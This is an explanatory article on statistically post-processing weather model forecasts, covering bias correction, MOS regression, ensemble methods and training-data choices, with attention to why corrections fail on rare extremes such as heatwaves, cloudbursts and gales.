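# Statistical post-processing of weather model output and its failures on rare extremes

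## What post-processing corrects

Statistical post-processing corrects a weather model's output after the model has run. Forecasters estimate how past forecasts relate to the weather that followed, then apply that relation to the newest forecast. If a model has run 2 °C too cold at an airport on most winter mornings, the simplest correction adds 2 °C. The US weather service has issued forecasts of this kind since 1968, and for everyday weather the corrected forecast is usually more accurate than the raw one. Forecasts of rare extremes are harder to correct. Before a record heatwave or a cloudburst, the predicted size or probability of the extreme may still be too low after correction (under-correction) or too high (over-correction). The correction's success depends a good deal on how clearly the model output separates days that turn extreme from days that only look as if they might.

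### Why a weather model repeats its mistakes

A numerical weather model uses the equations of atmospheric physics to calculate forward from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which draws on observations from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. It computes how the air will have moved, warmed or cooled a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from each result until the forecast extends to the following week. No computer can do this for every parcel of air, so the model divides the atmosphere into boxes and holds one temperature, one humidity and one wind for each. It represents anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud or a patch of snow, only through simplified formulas for its average effect. The model's terrain is also smoother than the real terrain, so peaks are too low and narrow valleys may disappear. Because these simplifications are the same in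 every run, many of the errors they cause recur.

The user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives the example of Vevey, a Swiss town on Lake Geneva, 412 m above sea level. On the 18 km grid of June 2023, the nearest land point was about 5 km away at a model altitude of 693 m. Air usually cools with height, so ECMWF corrects the raw temperature for the 281 m difference at a fixed rate of 5.5 °C per kilometre, which adds about 1.5 °C. This adjustment is reasonable on most days but fails in a temperature inversion, when cold air settles in the valley and the hillside is warmer than the town. Adding 1.5 °C then moves the forecast in the wrong direction. Finer grids do not remove the problem. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) reports that the Swiss weather service's model, with grid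 boxes of 2.2 km, still showed large temperature biases on valley floors and mountain tops.

Clouds, snow and soil also add errors. *Addressing biases in near-surface forecasts* (Haiden, Sandu and colleagues, 2018) compared ECMWF's forecasts with European weather stations. Forecasts for winter nights were 0.5 to 1 °C too cold across much of Europe, but several degrees too warm in parts of Scandinavia. Part of the Scandinavian error arose because the model treated the snowpack as a single layer, which cools slowly. On a clear, calm night, the top of real snow cools fast and chills the air above it.

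Correcting the model itself is better than post-processing where it works, but a change that reduces one error can increase another. In July 2017 ECMWF weakened the exchange of heat between vegetation and soil in its model, and the forecasts for summer nights, which had been too warm, improved. Weakening the exchange further would have made the winter forecasts worse.

### Errors that past cases reveal, and errors they hide

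A constant bias is the easiest error to find and remove, because the forecast misses by about the same amount in the same direction each time. A modest archive of past forecasts and observations is enough to detect it. Forecasts for Vevey would have this kind of bias without the height adjustment.

More often the bias depends on the situation, so a single constant cannot correct it. Haiden and colleagues sorted winter nights in central Europe by how far the model had misjudged the cloud cover. The more cloud the model missed, the more its forecasts were too cold, roughly in proportion. The bias was negligible on nights when the skies were almost clear both in the forecast and in reality. By day, missing cloud can instead make the forecast too warm. At noon on 19 January 2025, the low cloud over Budapest was thicker than the model had predicted, and ECMWF reports that this resulted in a forecast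 of −1 °C against an observed −3 °C.

Haiden and colleagues knew the size of the cloud error only in hindsight, but a correction can use only predictors, the quantities forecasters know when they issue the forecast, such as a forecast cloud cover of 40%. If the predictors are the same for a night when the model misses cloud and a night that really will be clear, both nights get the same correction, an average of what each needs. Haiden and colleagues suspect that a substantial part of the seemingly random error arises this way. *What is MOS?*, a guide to the classical regression method from the US weather agency NOAA, accordingly lists errors tied to the day's weather pattern among those the method does not correct.

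Past cases can also show that an ensemble has too little spread. An ensemble is a set of forecasts (members) for the same time, from slightly different starting states or model versions, and its spread indicates the uncertainty. With 50 members and a realistic spread, the observed value should fall outside the range of the members about 4 times in 100. If it does so 20 times in 100, the members are too similar. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) names this lack of spread and seasonal bias as the two notorious systematic errors of weather models.

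Post-processing cannot correct some other errors. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) lists the estimate of the starting state among the primary sources of error. Small errors in that estimate grow differently in each model run, so an archive shows their usual size but not their direction tomorrow. Archives also go out of date. ECMWF upgrades its model roughly once a year, and a correction that suited the old version may not suit the new one. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) gives two reasons why corrected probabilities can remain wrong: a changing relation between forecasts and observations, and a statistical distribution of the wrong shape for the variable. Sometimes the archive holds no case like the one being forecast. A forecaster with five summers of data, none hotter than 38 °C, can only estimate the model's bias at 41 °C by extrapolating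 from milder days.

### Probabilities and how to score them

Suppose the five members of an ensemble forecast high temperatures of 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33 °C for tomorrow. The mean is 31 °C. One member in five is above 32 °C, so the raw probability of a high above 32 °C is 20%.

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. Out of 100 days with a forecast 20% chance of exceeding 32 °C, about 20 should exceed it. Sharpness is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability, regardless of the outcome. At the same level of confidence, a range of 30 to 32 °C is sharper than one of 26 to 36 °C. A forecaster who gives the long-term frequency every day will be well calibrated in a stable climate, but the forecasts won't help distinguish one day from another. Gneiting (2014), in *Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts*, therefore sets the goal as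 the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

The Brier score of a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast that the day will pass 32 °C scores 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does and 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it does not. Forecasters average the score over many cases, and lower is better.

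The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the idea to the whole distribution. At each temperature, the gap is the difference between the forecast probability of staying at or below it and the 0 or 1 that the observation implies. The score is the sum of the squared gaps over all temperatures. Suppose the temperature reaches 34 °C. The gap is 0.2 between 29 and 30 °C and grows by 0.2 with each degree, reaching 1 between 33 and 34 °C. The squares add up to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1, or 2.2 °C. A single forecast of 31 °C would score 3 °C, since the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. The ensemble does better because some of its probability lay closer to 34 °C.

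Lower is better here too. But because most days in the sample are ordinary, a correction can improve the average CRPS without improving the forecasts of extremes. Some versions of the score therefore count only values above a chosen threshold.

### What counts as an extreme, and what comes before it

In post-processing, an extreme is a value beyond a high local percentile, a warning threshold or a past record. These definitions leave very different amounts of data to learn from. Dorrington, Grams and colleagues (2023), in *Domino*, define a heavy-rain day as one when a region's total exceeds the 90th percentile for the season. Over 43 years this gives nearly 400 such days for each region and season, although they concede that some do little harm. Warning thresholds are closer to what the public cares about. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, maps heavy rain by warning level,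 with more than 15 mm in an hour for level 2 and more than 25 mm for level 3.

Records are the hardest case for post-processing. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, define a record as a day hotter than any day of the same calendar month at the same place from 1979 to 2017. They also use the 99th percentile, a less strict threshold. Of the 1,209 July days in those 39 years, about 12 lie above the 99th percentile and, by definition, none lies above the record.

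How well anyone can forecast such a day depends on the precursor signal, which is the information in the predictors that separates cases that become extreme from cases that do not. *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?* (2008) defines a precursor as a structure in the data that typically comes before an event, and allows for events without one. Dorrington and colleagues measure a precursor's strength as the ratio of the event's probability when the precursor is present to its overall probability. A rain day in the top tenth has an overall probability of 10%. A weather pattern that raises this to 40% has a ratio of 4, while one that raises it to 11% has a ratio of 1.1 and is almost useless.

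A model may predict the large-scale flow correctly but not the heavy rain it brings, so the flow can help to predict an extreme that the model's rain forecast misses. Dorrington and colleagues therefore searched the winds, pressure patterns and moisture transport around the North Atlantic, and found precursors that help to predict heavy European rain two to six days ahead, depending on region and season.

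The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America had a strong signal several days in advance. Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting the unprecedented* that 100% of ECMWF's ensemble members then exceeded the maximum of the climatology, the reference for what is usual at that place and season. More than a week ahead, the forecasts had not captured the extreme temperatures. The same event can therefore have a weak signal in one forecast and a strong signal in another issued a few days later.

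In October 2023, Hurricane Otis's winds strengthened by 90 knots (about 167 km/h) in 21 hours, and it struck Acapulco, Mexico, as a Category 5 storm. *Hurricane Otis*, the US National Hurricane Center's report (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024), describes early model forecasts that were much too weak, including some in which the storm died out. Less than 24 hours before the peak, the Center's statistical aids, which estimate the chance of rapid strengthening partly from model output, did not show it as likely. The storm then exceeded every one of their thresholds. One reason was that the models had initially forecast more wind shear, which hinders hurricanes, than Otis encountered, and a statistical scheme that uses such a forecast as input inherits the error.

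### From hand-drawn maps to neural networks

Statistical forecasting is older than numerical weather models. *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), a first-hand history, describes a 1948 study in which William Klein of the US Weather Bureau related winter rain in the Tennessee Valley to the pressure pattern aloft. His method picked the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time with maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. Klein waited for better forecast maps, and in 1959 he and his colleagues published regressions for five-day mean temperatures based on the same approach. It became known as "perfect prognosis", and it fits the relation on observed maps, then applies it to forecast maps as if they were perfect. The equations contain no information about errors in the forecast maps, so those errors pass into the result.

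Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, also at the Weather Bureau, fitted the relation to the model's own forecasts instead. The first such product, surface wind forecasts for 105 stations in the eastern United States, appeared in June 1968. Klein's perfect-prognosis temperature forecasts for 131 cities followed that September. Rain probability forecasts for the contiguous United States began in January 1972. Dallavalle (2020) credits Glahn and Lowry's December 1972 paper with defining the method as model output statistics, or MOS.

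Basic MOS turns one model run into one corrected value. ECMWF had run an ensemble operationally since December 1992, but the two methods that Gneiting treats as the state of the art for ensembles both date from 2005. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) predicts a full distribution whose centre and spread depend on the ensemble's mean and variance. Bayesian model averaging puts a distribution around each member and takes their weighted sum. Gneiting cites studies in which EMOS forecasts of surface temperature were as good as raw forecasts with lead times two to four days shorter. Yet he reported in 2014 that most European weather services that post-processed ECMWF's output still corrected only the bias of a single run.

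Serious use of neural networks for post-processing began in 2018, when Stephan Rasp and Sebastian Lerch trained one to predict temperature distributions at German weather stations from many predictors. AI weather models, which produce the forecast itself, came later, and their output also needs correcting.

### The steps in order

1. Gather pairs of past forecasts and observations, as far as possible from the model version now in use, and check how many extremes they contain.
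2. Choose the predictors and fit a simple correction, for a single value or for the whole distribution.
3. Look for the cases in which the corrected forecast still fails, and work out whether a weak signal, a short archive or an unsuitable distribution is to blame.
4. Score the correction on cases that played no part in the fit, over all days and then for the rare events, including the days on which the forecast gave an extreme a high probability and none came.
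5. Pick a remedy that fits the cause, and keep it only if it beats the simple correction on the same cases.
6. Repeat the check, and if necessary the fit, whenever the weather model changes.

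## Gathering training data that contain extremes

Forecasters first choose the past forecasts and observations they will use to fit a correction. A few months of data may be enough for everyday weather, but will often contain no extremes. *STATISTICS METHODS*, a training slide from the US Weather Prediction Center, lists short samples and changing weather models among the drawbacks of statistical forecasting, and notes that extremes "are often not in the statistical sample".

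### How many extremes to expect

An event that happens at a station on 1 day in 1,000 will occur about 1.1 times, on average, in three years of data (1,095 days). If the days are independent, the chance that the data contain no example is 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵, or about 33%. Hot days tend to come in runs, so for extreme heat the chance is higher.

One example is also too few to fit a regression. Hess (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Forecasts for Severe Weather at Deutscher Wetterdienst*, gives a rule of thumb from the German weather service (DWD) of at least ten events for every predictor. Recording ten 1-in-1,000-day events at a single station takes about 27 years. For rain of more than 15 mm in an hour, which a German gauge records about once a year, it would take about ten years.

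Calm days have to stay in the training set, even though they make up nearly all of the data. Hess warns against saving effort by training only on severe days. A predictor may be high on every severe day in the sample and just as high on many calm days that the sample leaves out. The correction would then forecast severe weather on those calm days too, causing more false alarms.

### Observed or forecast predictors

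Perfect prognosis is trained on observed or analysed predictors (an analysis is a forecasting centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at a given time). Because it doesn't use past forecasts, its training record can go back decades and contain many more extremes than the record for MOS, which is only as long as the archive of the model's own forecasts.

The longer record has a drawback. MetEd's *Intelligent Use of Model-Derived Products*, a training module for forecasters, gives the example of someone who expects cloud wherever the relative humidity reaches 70%. If the model is too dry, it may forecast only 60% on cloudy days, and the rule misses the cloud. MOS would use the lower threshold, because it is fitted to the model's humidity rather than the actual humidity.

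A model upgrade reverses the advantage of MOS over perfect prognosis. Suppose a model has been running 2 °C too cold and the new version removes the error. A perfect-prognosis forecast is then right from the first day, but MOS keeps adding 2 °C and is too warm until forecasters refit it. Hess notes that regressions with many predictors are more vulnerable than simple ones, because a systematic change in any predictor alters the forecast in proportion to that predictor's weight.

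Perfect prognosis also cannot allow for forecasts getting worse with lead time. It gives a forecast of 41 °C for next week the same weight as one for tomorrow. MOS is fitted separately for each lead time, so it gives the week-ahead forecast less weight and moves the result towards the average. This usually makes MOS more accurate over all days, but it also weakens some correct forecasts of extremes. EMOS and most other current methods follow the MOS design, so the length of the forecast archive limits them all.

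### Recent days, long archives and reforecasts

With a rolling window, forecasters refit the correction every day on the most recent cases. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) gives 20 to 40 days as the usual length. The correction adapts to the seasons, and a few weeks after a weather model is upgraded, the window contains only forecasts from the new version. But a 40-day window at one station has a 96% chance of containing no 1-in-1,000-day event.

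Sometimes only a short record is available. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, corrected wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble. The ensemble became operational on 1 July 2025 and their data ended at the end of November, so they had only five months of forecasts. A 30-day training window gave unstable fits at lead times beyond ten days, so they used 60 days, which left 79 days for testing. At some stations, very high winds in the training window pushed the EMOS fit to a large negative centre with a very large spread, and they had to add a penalty on large coefficients to prevent this. ECMWF upgraded both this ensemble and its physics-based one on 12 May 2026, so the data come from versions that are no longer running.

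Training on a longer archive, where one exists, usually gives better forecasts. Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared training schemes for temperature forecasts at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The standard scheme used a 40-day window. A second added the 81 days around the same date in up to four earlier years, and a third fitted a smooth seasonal curve to four full years. Both multi-year schemes improved the CRPS by about 3 to 5%. The coefficients of the 40-day fit fluctuated from week to week, while those of the other two changed gradually.

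Lang and colleagues chose their dates to include ECMWF's change of grid in March 2016, which altered the height of the model's terrain. They expected this to hurt the schemes trained on longer archives. Just after the change, the multi-year schemes were no longer better than the short window at the Alpine stations, but they led there again once the training data included some of the new forecasts. In the plains and foothills, they stayed ahead. These scores are averages over all days, so they don't directly show what happened to extreme temperatures. But the multi-year schemes did better because more data make the estimates less erratic, and this should apply even more strongly to rare events.

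A training window can be longer than 40 days without covering the whole archive. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that a rolling window of 720 days was close to optimal for EMOS at Frankfurt, Brussels, Zurich and London Heathrow. Training only on data from the same season would have been preferable in principle, but the loss of data outweighed the benefit of the closer match. Even a 720-day window has a 49% chance of containing no example of a 1-in-1,000-day event.

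Forecasters can also account for a model upgrade by adding to the regression a predictor that is 1 before the change and 0 after it, which lets the two versions have different constant biases. Hess notes that this does not correct biases that depend on other variables. If the old model was too cold only under cloud, a single shift will be wrong on both cloudy and clear nights.

A reforecast is a forecast for a past date made with the current model. Reforecasts provide a long record from a single model version, and twenty years of daily reforecasts would contain about seven of the 1-in-1,000-day events. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* points out that they take computing time a centre could otherwise spend on a finer grid. When DWD upgraded its regional model in 2018, it could produce only one year of reforecasts. Hess found that adding that year, together with the version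 indicator, made no significant difference compared with training on the old model alone. He concluded that for rare events a long series matters more than an unchanged model.

*Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) proposes calculating how a model change should alter the regression, which takes less computation than rerunning all the past forecasts. The method worked for lead times of up to four days, but it was tested in a simplified model of the atmosphere and may not work in a full one.

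### One station, a group or all of them

Fitting each station separately preserves local effects, such as a valley that funnels the wind, but leaves the fewest extremes for each fit. Forecasters can instead pool stations with a similar climate, or fit one relation to all stations together. Pooling matters more for methods with more coefficients. Kocsis and Baran fitted EMOS, which has four coefficients, separately at each of their 9,246 stations, but sorted the stations into 100 groups to fit a more flexible method.

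DWD pools data from more stations for rarer events. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports that DWD estimates gusts station by station for thresholds up to 27 knots (50 km/h) and in nine groups of stations for thresholds above 33 knots (61 km/h). Even these groups have too little data for the highest warning level, 38.6 m/s (139 km/h). In one group on the north German plain, the strongest gust in the training data was 25.4 m/s. DWD therefore estimates the gust speed locally, then uses that estimate as the only predictor in a relation fitted to all stations. Pooling all stations gave Hess more than 130 events above 38.6 m/s in six years.

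Most of those events come from the coast and the mountains, and the relation assumes that a given forecast speed means the same inland as it does there. The figure of 130 also overstates the evidence, because it counts stations and forecast runs separately and can include the same gale many times.

The same problem affects any pooled sample. Three years of data from 100 stations should contain about 110 station-days with a 1-in-1,000-day event. If each storm brings the event to 20 stations at once, the 110 cases come from five or six storms. If every storm hits all 100 stations, they come from about one storm, and the chance of having no case is 33%, the same as for a single station.

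Pooling *n* stations whose events have an average correlation of *r* gives an event frequency about as uncertain as one from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent stations, which is called the effective number of stations. With 100 stations and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 9. Pooling should help more with short, heavy rain than with winter gusts, because a cloudburst may hit one gauge and miss the next, while a winter gale covers much of a country.

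Primo and colleagues also pooled data across time, training one neural network on 19 lead times and two daily runs together. This made the training set 38 times as large but improved the forecasts only slightly. A likely reason is that all 38 versions of a day sample much the same weather. This dependence can also make test results look too good. If data from some stations in a storm are in the training set and data from others are in the test set, the correction is tested on a storm that it was partly trained on. Splitting the data by date and keeping each storm entirely in one set avoids this.

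### A grid box and a rain gauge

A model value describes a whole grid box, while a station measures one point in it. Suppose a cloudburst drops 40 mm in an hour on a quarter of a box and the rest stays dry, so the box average is 10 mm. A gauge placed at random in the box has a 25% chance of recording 40 mm, and otherwise it records nothing. When forecasts are paired with gauge readings, a perfect forecast of the average therefore looks 30 mm too low if the gauge was under the cloudburst and 10 mm too high if it was not.

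The probability of more than 15 mm is 25% at the gauge, 100% somewhere in the box and zero for the box average. Forecasters have to decide which of these to predict and choose observations to match. For area forecasts, DWD counts an event in an ensemble member if any point in a block of 10 by 10 grid points, about 22 km across, exceeds the threshold. Hess recommends checking such forecasts against gauge-adjusted radar data, since a gauge alone will miss many events.

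To forecast rain at a single point, the correction has to learn how widely local rain varies around the grid-box average. ecPoint, which *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* describes as already in operation, learns this separately for different types of weather, because local rain varies much more in showers than in steady rain.

Gust forecasts have a similar problem on exposed coasts and summits, and the size of the grid box matters. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a grid of about 9 km, with the AI ensemble, which has a grid of about 30 km. Before correction, the physics-based wind forecasts matched station observations better at every lead time, which they attribute partly to the finer grid. Correction removed most of the difference.

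### A German archive in practice

The CIENS dataset shows the combined effect of these choices. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts from DWD's regional ensemble at 170 German stations from 8 December 2010 to 30 June 2023. The dataset includes two runs a day, each with 20 members and hourly forecasts of 55 variables up to 21 hours ahead. The matching observations cover pressure, temperature, hourly rain, wind speed, wind direction and gusts. The archive spans three main model versions, and the last two columns show the results of the earlier arithmetic for each.

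| Model version | Forecasts in the archive | Grid spacing | Days | Expected 1-in-1,000-day events per station | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSMO-DE | Dec 2010 to May 2018 | 2.8 km | about 2,720 | 2.7 | 7% |
| COSMO-D2 | May 2018 to Feb 2021 | 2.2 km | about 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |
| ICON-D2 | Feb 2021 to June 2023 | 2.2 km | about 870 | 0.9 | 42% |
| All three | Dec 2010 to June 2023 | mixed | about 4,590 | 4.6 | 1% |

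A forecaster who uses only the latest version can expect less than one event per station. Using all three versions gives between four and five, still too few for a single predictor under the rule of ten. Pooling these events across all 170 stations gives about 780 station-days, though they come from far fewer storms. For the rarest events, a forecaster with this archive needs both the old versions and the pooling.

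Model upgrades can change the predictors in ways that are easy to overlook. Besides values at the nearest grid point, CIENS gives averages over the surrounding 11 by 11 and 21 by 21 points, which help where the nearest point represents a station poorly. The 11 by 11 block was about 31 km across before May 2018 and about 24 km afterwards, under the same predictor name.

The upgrades hurt some methods more than others. In preliminary tests, Primo and colleagues got better results with EMOS when they used only data since the last upgrade than when they used a longer period with version indicators. Their neural networks did slightly better with the longer period. The comparison covered gusts above 25 knots (46 km/h), DWD's lowest warning level, so it provides little evidence about severe gales. DWD's own regression used the whole archive, with a version indicator and double weight for the ICON-D2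 forecasts.

A correction can still work reasonably well on average after the weather model is upgraded. Lerch and colleagues trained EMOS for gusts on the years up to 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2023, when nearly all the forecasts came from ICON-D2, a model absent from the training data. EMOS still lowered the average CRPS from 1.12 to 0.97 m/s. DWD has kept changing the model since the archive ended, with four updates in roughly the first seven months of 2024. The update on 9 July revised the calculation of gusts, so a correction for current forecasts would also need newer pairs of forecasts and observations.

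## Correcting a single forecast with a linear rule

A linear rule turns one forecast into one corrected value. The simplest version shifts every forecast by the same amount. Forecasters can also let the shift change from week to week, estimate a slope from past data, or add more predictors.

### Subtracting the mean error

The mean error is the average forecast minus the average observation in the training data, and the correction subtracts it from each new forecast. This shifts every forecast by the same amount, so a forecast 15 °C above the model's average ends up 15 °C above the station's average.

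Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2012), in *Toward post-processing ensemble forecasts based on hindcasts*, compared this shift with a three-predictor regression at nine Belgian stations, using ECMWF reforecasts for 14 weeks of summer. They measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and observation. The shift alone removed more than 95% of the error in surface pressure at inland stations, where most of the error comes from a wrong station height. It also beat the regression for daytime temperature. The shift barely improved wind forecasts, because the model's average wind was already about right and only the size of its variations was wrong.

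### Letting the bias drift

Biases change with the season and with the model version, so many centres update the estimate every day. The "decaying average" does this with one line of arithmetic:

new bias = (1 − α) × old bias + α × latest error

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and an error *k* days older than the latest one has a weight of α(1 − α)*ᵏ*. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction use α = 0.02, which Cui, Lou and colleagues equate with roughly the past 50 to 60 days of information in *Post Processing Methods*. Half of the total weight then falls on the latest 34 days, compared with the latest week when α = 0.1.

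With a larger α, the correction follows the bias more closely but also follows more of the noise. Glahn (2012), in *Bias Correction of MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Forecasts*, tried four values at 1,319 US stations, on forecasts that MOS had already corrected once. The largest, 0.1, generally left the smallest temperature bias but increased the average size of the errors in the cool season. Values of 0.025 to 0.05 did best overall. At Appleton, Minnesota, the forecasts were too low for a few days in October, but the correction with α = 0.1 did not reach its peak of 2.5 °F (1.4 °C) until the run of low forecasts was over. Some delay is unavoidable, since nobody knows the error of a five-day forecast until five days have passed. Zhu and Cui (2013), in *Optimum Usage of Prior Forecast Information for Bias Correction*, report that the best α depends on lead time, variable, season and region.

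A Kalman filter calculates the weight instead of fixing it. In its simplest form the weight is *P* / (*P* + *V*), where *P* is the uncertainty of the current bias estimate, expressed as a variance, and *V* is the variance of the daily errors around the bias. If *P* is 1 and *V* is 4, the weight is 0.2, and an error 3 °C larger than expected raises the estimate by 0.6 °C. Each update reduces *P*, and the filter then adds a little back to allow for drift in the bias. If *V* and the daily addition stay constant, the weight approaches a constant value and the filter becomes a decaying average. Japan's weather service corrects its surface temperature forecasts with a Kalman filter (Inoue, Sekiyama and Kudo, 2024, *Development of a Temperature Prediction Method Combining Deep Neural Networks*).

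These methods perform worst when the weather changes. *Effects of Model Resolution and Statistical Postprocessing on Shelter Temperature and Wind* (Müller, 2011) compared a Kalman filter with MOS regression over one year at about 1,150 stations in central Europe. The average temperature error was below 1.5 °C at more than 1,000 stations with MOS, at about 750 with the filter and at 400 to 550 with the raw forecasts. On most days the filter was almost as good as MOS. Much of the difference between them came from a few days when the weather shifted and the filter was still correcting for the bias of the previous regime.

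The first day of a heatwave is often such a day. The extreme can then make the forecasts that follow it worse. With α = 0.1, a miss of 6 °C shifts the next correction by 0.6 °C, whether or not the cause persists. To guard against faulty data, Glahn later limited the error used in the average to 20 °F (11 °C) for a one-day forecast and 40 °F (22 °C) for an eleven-day one.

### Regression on one predictor

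MOS in its simplest form fits a straight line, corrected = *a* + *b* × forecast, to past pairs. Least squares picks the *a* and *b* that make the mean squared error as small as possible. If *f* is a forecast, *o* the matching observation, and *f̄* and *ō* are their averages, the solution is

*b* = Σ(*f* − *f̄*)(*o* − *ō*) / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)²

*a* = *ō* − *b f̄*

Five pairs of temperatures in °C are enough to work it through by hand.

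| Forecast | Observation | *f* − *f̄* | *o* − *ō* | Product | (*f* − *f̄*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | −8 | −6 | 48 | 64 |
| 14 | 16 | −4 | −3 | 12 | 16 |
| 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 23 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 26 | 24 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 64 |
| Mean 18 | Mean 19 | | | Sum 116 | Sum 160 |

The slope is 116/160 = 0.725 and the intercept is 19 − 0.725 × 18 = 5.95. If the model then forecasts 38 °C, the regression gives 5.95 + 0.725 × 38 = 33.5 °C. Past forecasts averaged 1 °C too cold, so removing the mean error instead gives 39 °C. The two methods move the forecast in opposite directions, and their results differ by 5.5 °C.

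An identity shows where the low slope comes from:

slope = correlation × (observed spread / forecast spread)

Spread here means the standard deviation over the training days. The correlation is 116/√(160 × 86) = 0.99, where 86 is the sum of the squared (*o* − *ō*) values. The spread ratio is √(86/160) = 0.73, so it accounts for nearly all of the reduction. This model ranks the days almost perfectly but exaggerates the differences between them, and the regression scales those differences down.

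A low slope can also come from a weak correlation between forecasts and observations. If the spreads were unchanged but the correlation were 0.5, the slope would be 0.37 and a forecast of 38 °C would become 26.3 °C. The regression would then be pulling the forecast towards the average because the model is often wrong. The slope alone doesn't distinguish the two causes, so it is worth calculating both the correlation and the ratio of the spreads.

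On the training pairs, regression reduces the mean squared error from 3.8 to 0.38, while removing the mean error reduces it only to 2.8. But the warmest training forecast was 26 °C, so 38 °C lies far outside the data. Even if the relationship stays linear up to 38 °C and the errors follow a normal distribution, fitting the line to only five pairs gives a 95% range of about 28.6 to 38.4 °C. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the line. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) reports that allowing for this uncertainty improved the skill and reliability of the corrected forecasts in all three of its data sets.

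US forecast offices have used software called Boise Verify, which refits such a line on the latest 30 days. Glahn (2013), in *A Comparison of Two Methods of Bias Correcting MOS Temperature and Dewpoint*, calls extending the line beyond the data "dangerous". The software drops the regression and removes only the mean error when a forecast is more than 3 standard deviations from the recent mean forecast. Between 1.5 and 3 standard deviations, it blends the two corrections. The forecast of 38 °C is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, so this rule would give 39 °C. The rule avoids an extreme slope from a poor fit, but it also extrapolates, with a slope of 1 instead of 0.725, and we can't tell from five mild days which slope is right.

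Glahn compared the 30-day regression with a decaying average, again on MOS forecasts at the 1,319 stations. The regression produced more temperature errors above 15 °F (8 °C) than the decaying average, especially beyond three days ahead. Beyond seven days, its average error was larger than with no second correction. A month of data was evidently too little to estimate a slope for the longer forecasts.

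### Adding predictors

With several predictors the rule becomes

corrected = *c*₀ + *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *cₖxₖ*

and least squares again supplies the coefficients. In matrix form they are (**V**ᵀ**V**)⁻¹**V**ᵀ**x**, where **V** holds the predictors and **x** the observations, all as differences from their means. Forecast cloud cover, for instance, can lower the corrected temperature on clear nights and raise it on cloudy ones.

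An extra predictor helps most if it varies with the model's own error. *The correction of forecast errors based on MOS* (Vannitsem, 2009) found that the best addition to the forecast of surface temperature was the temperature about 1.5 km up in central Belgium, and the flow of heat between surface and air on the coast. MOS did not improve forecasts of the temperature 1.5 km up. Vannitsem attributes the errors at that height mainly to the estimate of the starting state, and regression can only partly correct such errors.

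Each added coefficient also gives the equation another way to overfit, which means matching accidents in the training data. With five training pairs, an equation with an intercept and four predictors made of random numbers would normally reproduce all five observations exactly and be useless on the sixth day.

Near-duplicate predictors can make the fitted coefficients unreliable even in larger samples. Suppose two forecast temperatures agree to within a few tenths of a degree on nearly every training day. Five times the first minus four times the second is then close to either alone, and the regression may select that combination because it happens to fit the noise better. On an unusual day when the first forecast is 30 °C and the second is 28 °C, the equation gives 38 °C. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large coefficients.

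The usual defence against overfitting is to choose only a few predictors, one at a time. At the German weather service, Hess starts with more than 300 candidates and first picks the one most closely correlated with the observations. The next pick is the candidate most closely correlated with the remaining errors, so a near-duplicate of the first is seldom chosen. Selection stops at ten predictors, or earlier if no candidate passes a significance test. The test has to be strict because at the usual 5% level, 300 useless candidates would yield about 15 false discoveries. Hess therefore divides a level of 0.18 by the number of candidates, which gives 0.0006.

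In their Belgian tests, Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem instead kept the candidate predictor that most reduced the error on data left out of the fit. They started with 81 candidates, and three were enough. For temperature, three predictors did better than one or five.

### What the straight line assumes

A residual is the observation minus the corrected forecast. Plotting the residuals against the forecast shows most failures of a linear rule, as long as the data include the conditions under which the rule fails. If the rule is adequate, the points form a level band around zero.

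If the true relation is curved, the band of residuals is curved too. Residuals above zero at both ends and below zero in the middle mean that the line is too low for the coldest and hottest forecasts. Two separate groups of points suggest that the rule has merged two relations. At Ukkel, near Brussels, day and night forecasts had different biases, and a single line through both had a lower slope than the separate fits. The residual plot can't show how well the line fits beyond the range of the training data. If hot days become hotter still once the soil has dried out, but every training summer was wet, the residuals won't show that effect.

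Ordinary regression also assumes that the errors have the same variance everywhere. A band of residuals that widens to the right shows that the variance is not constant. This is common for wind and rain. A forecast of 2 mm of rain usually has a smaller error than a forecast of 40 mm, although a cloudburst can still make the 2 mm forecast badly wrong. When the variance is uneven, the few days with large scatter have too much influence on the line, and a single error margin for all days is too narrow for the extremes. Hess fits a second regression to the absolute residuals, so that the expected error can change with the situation.

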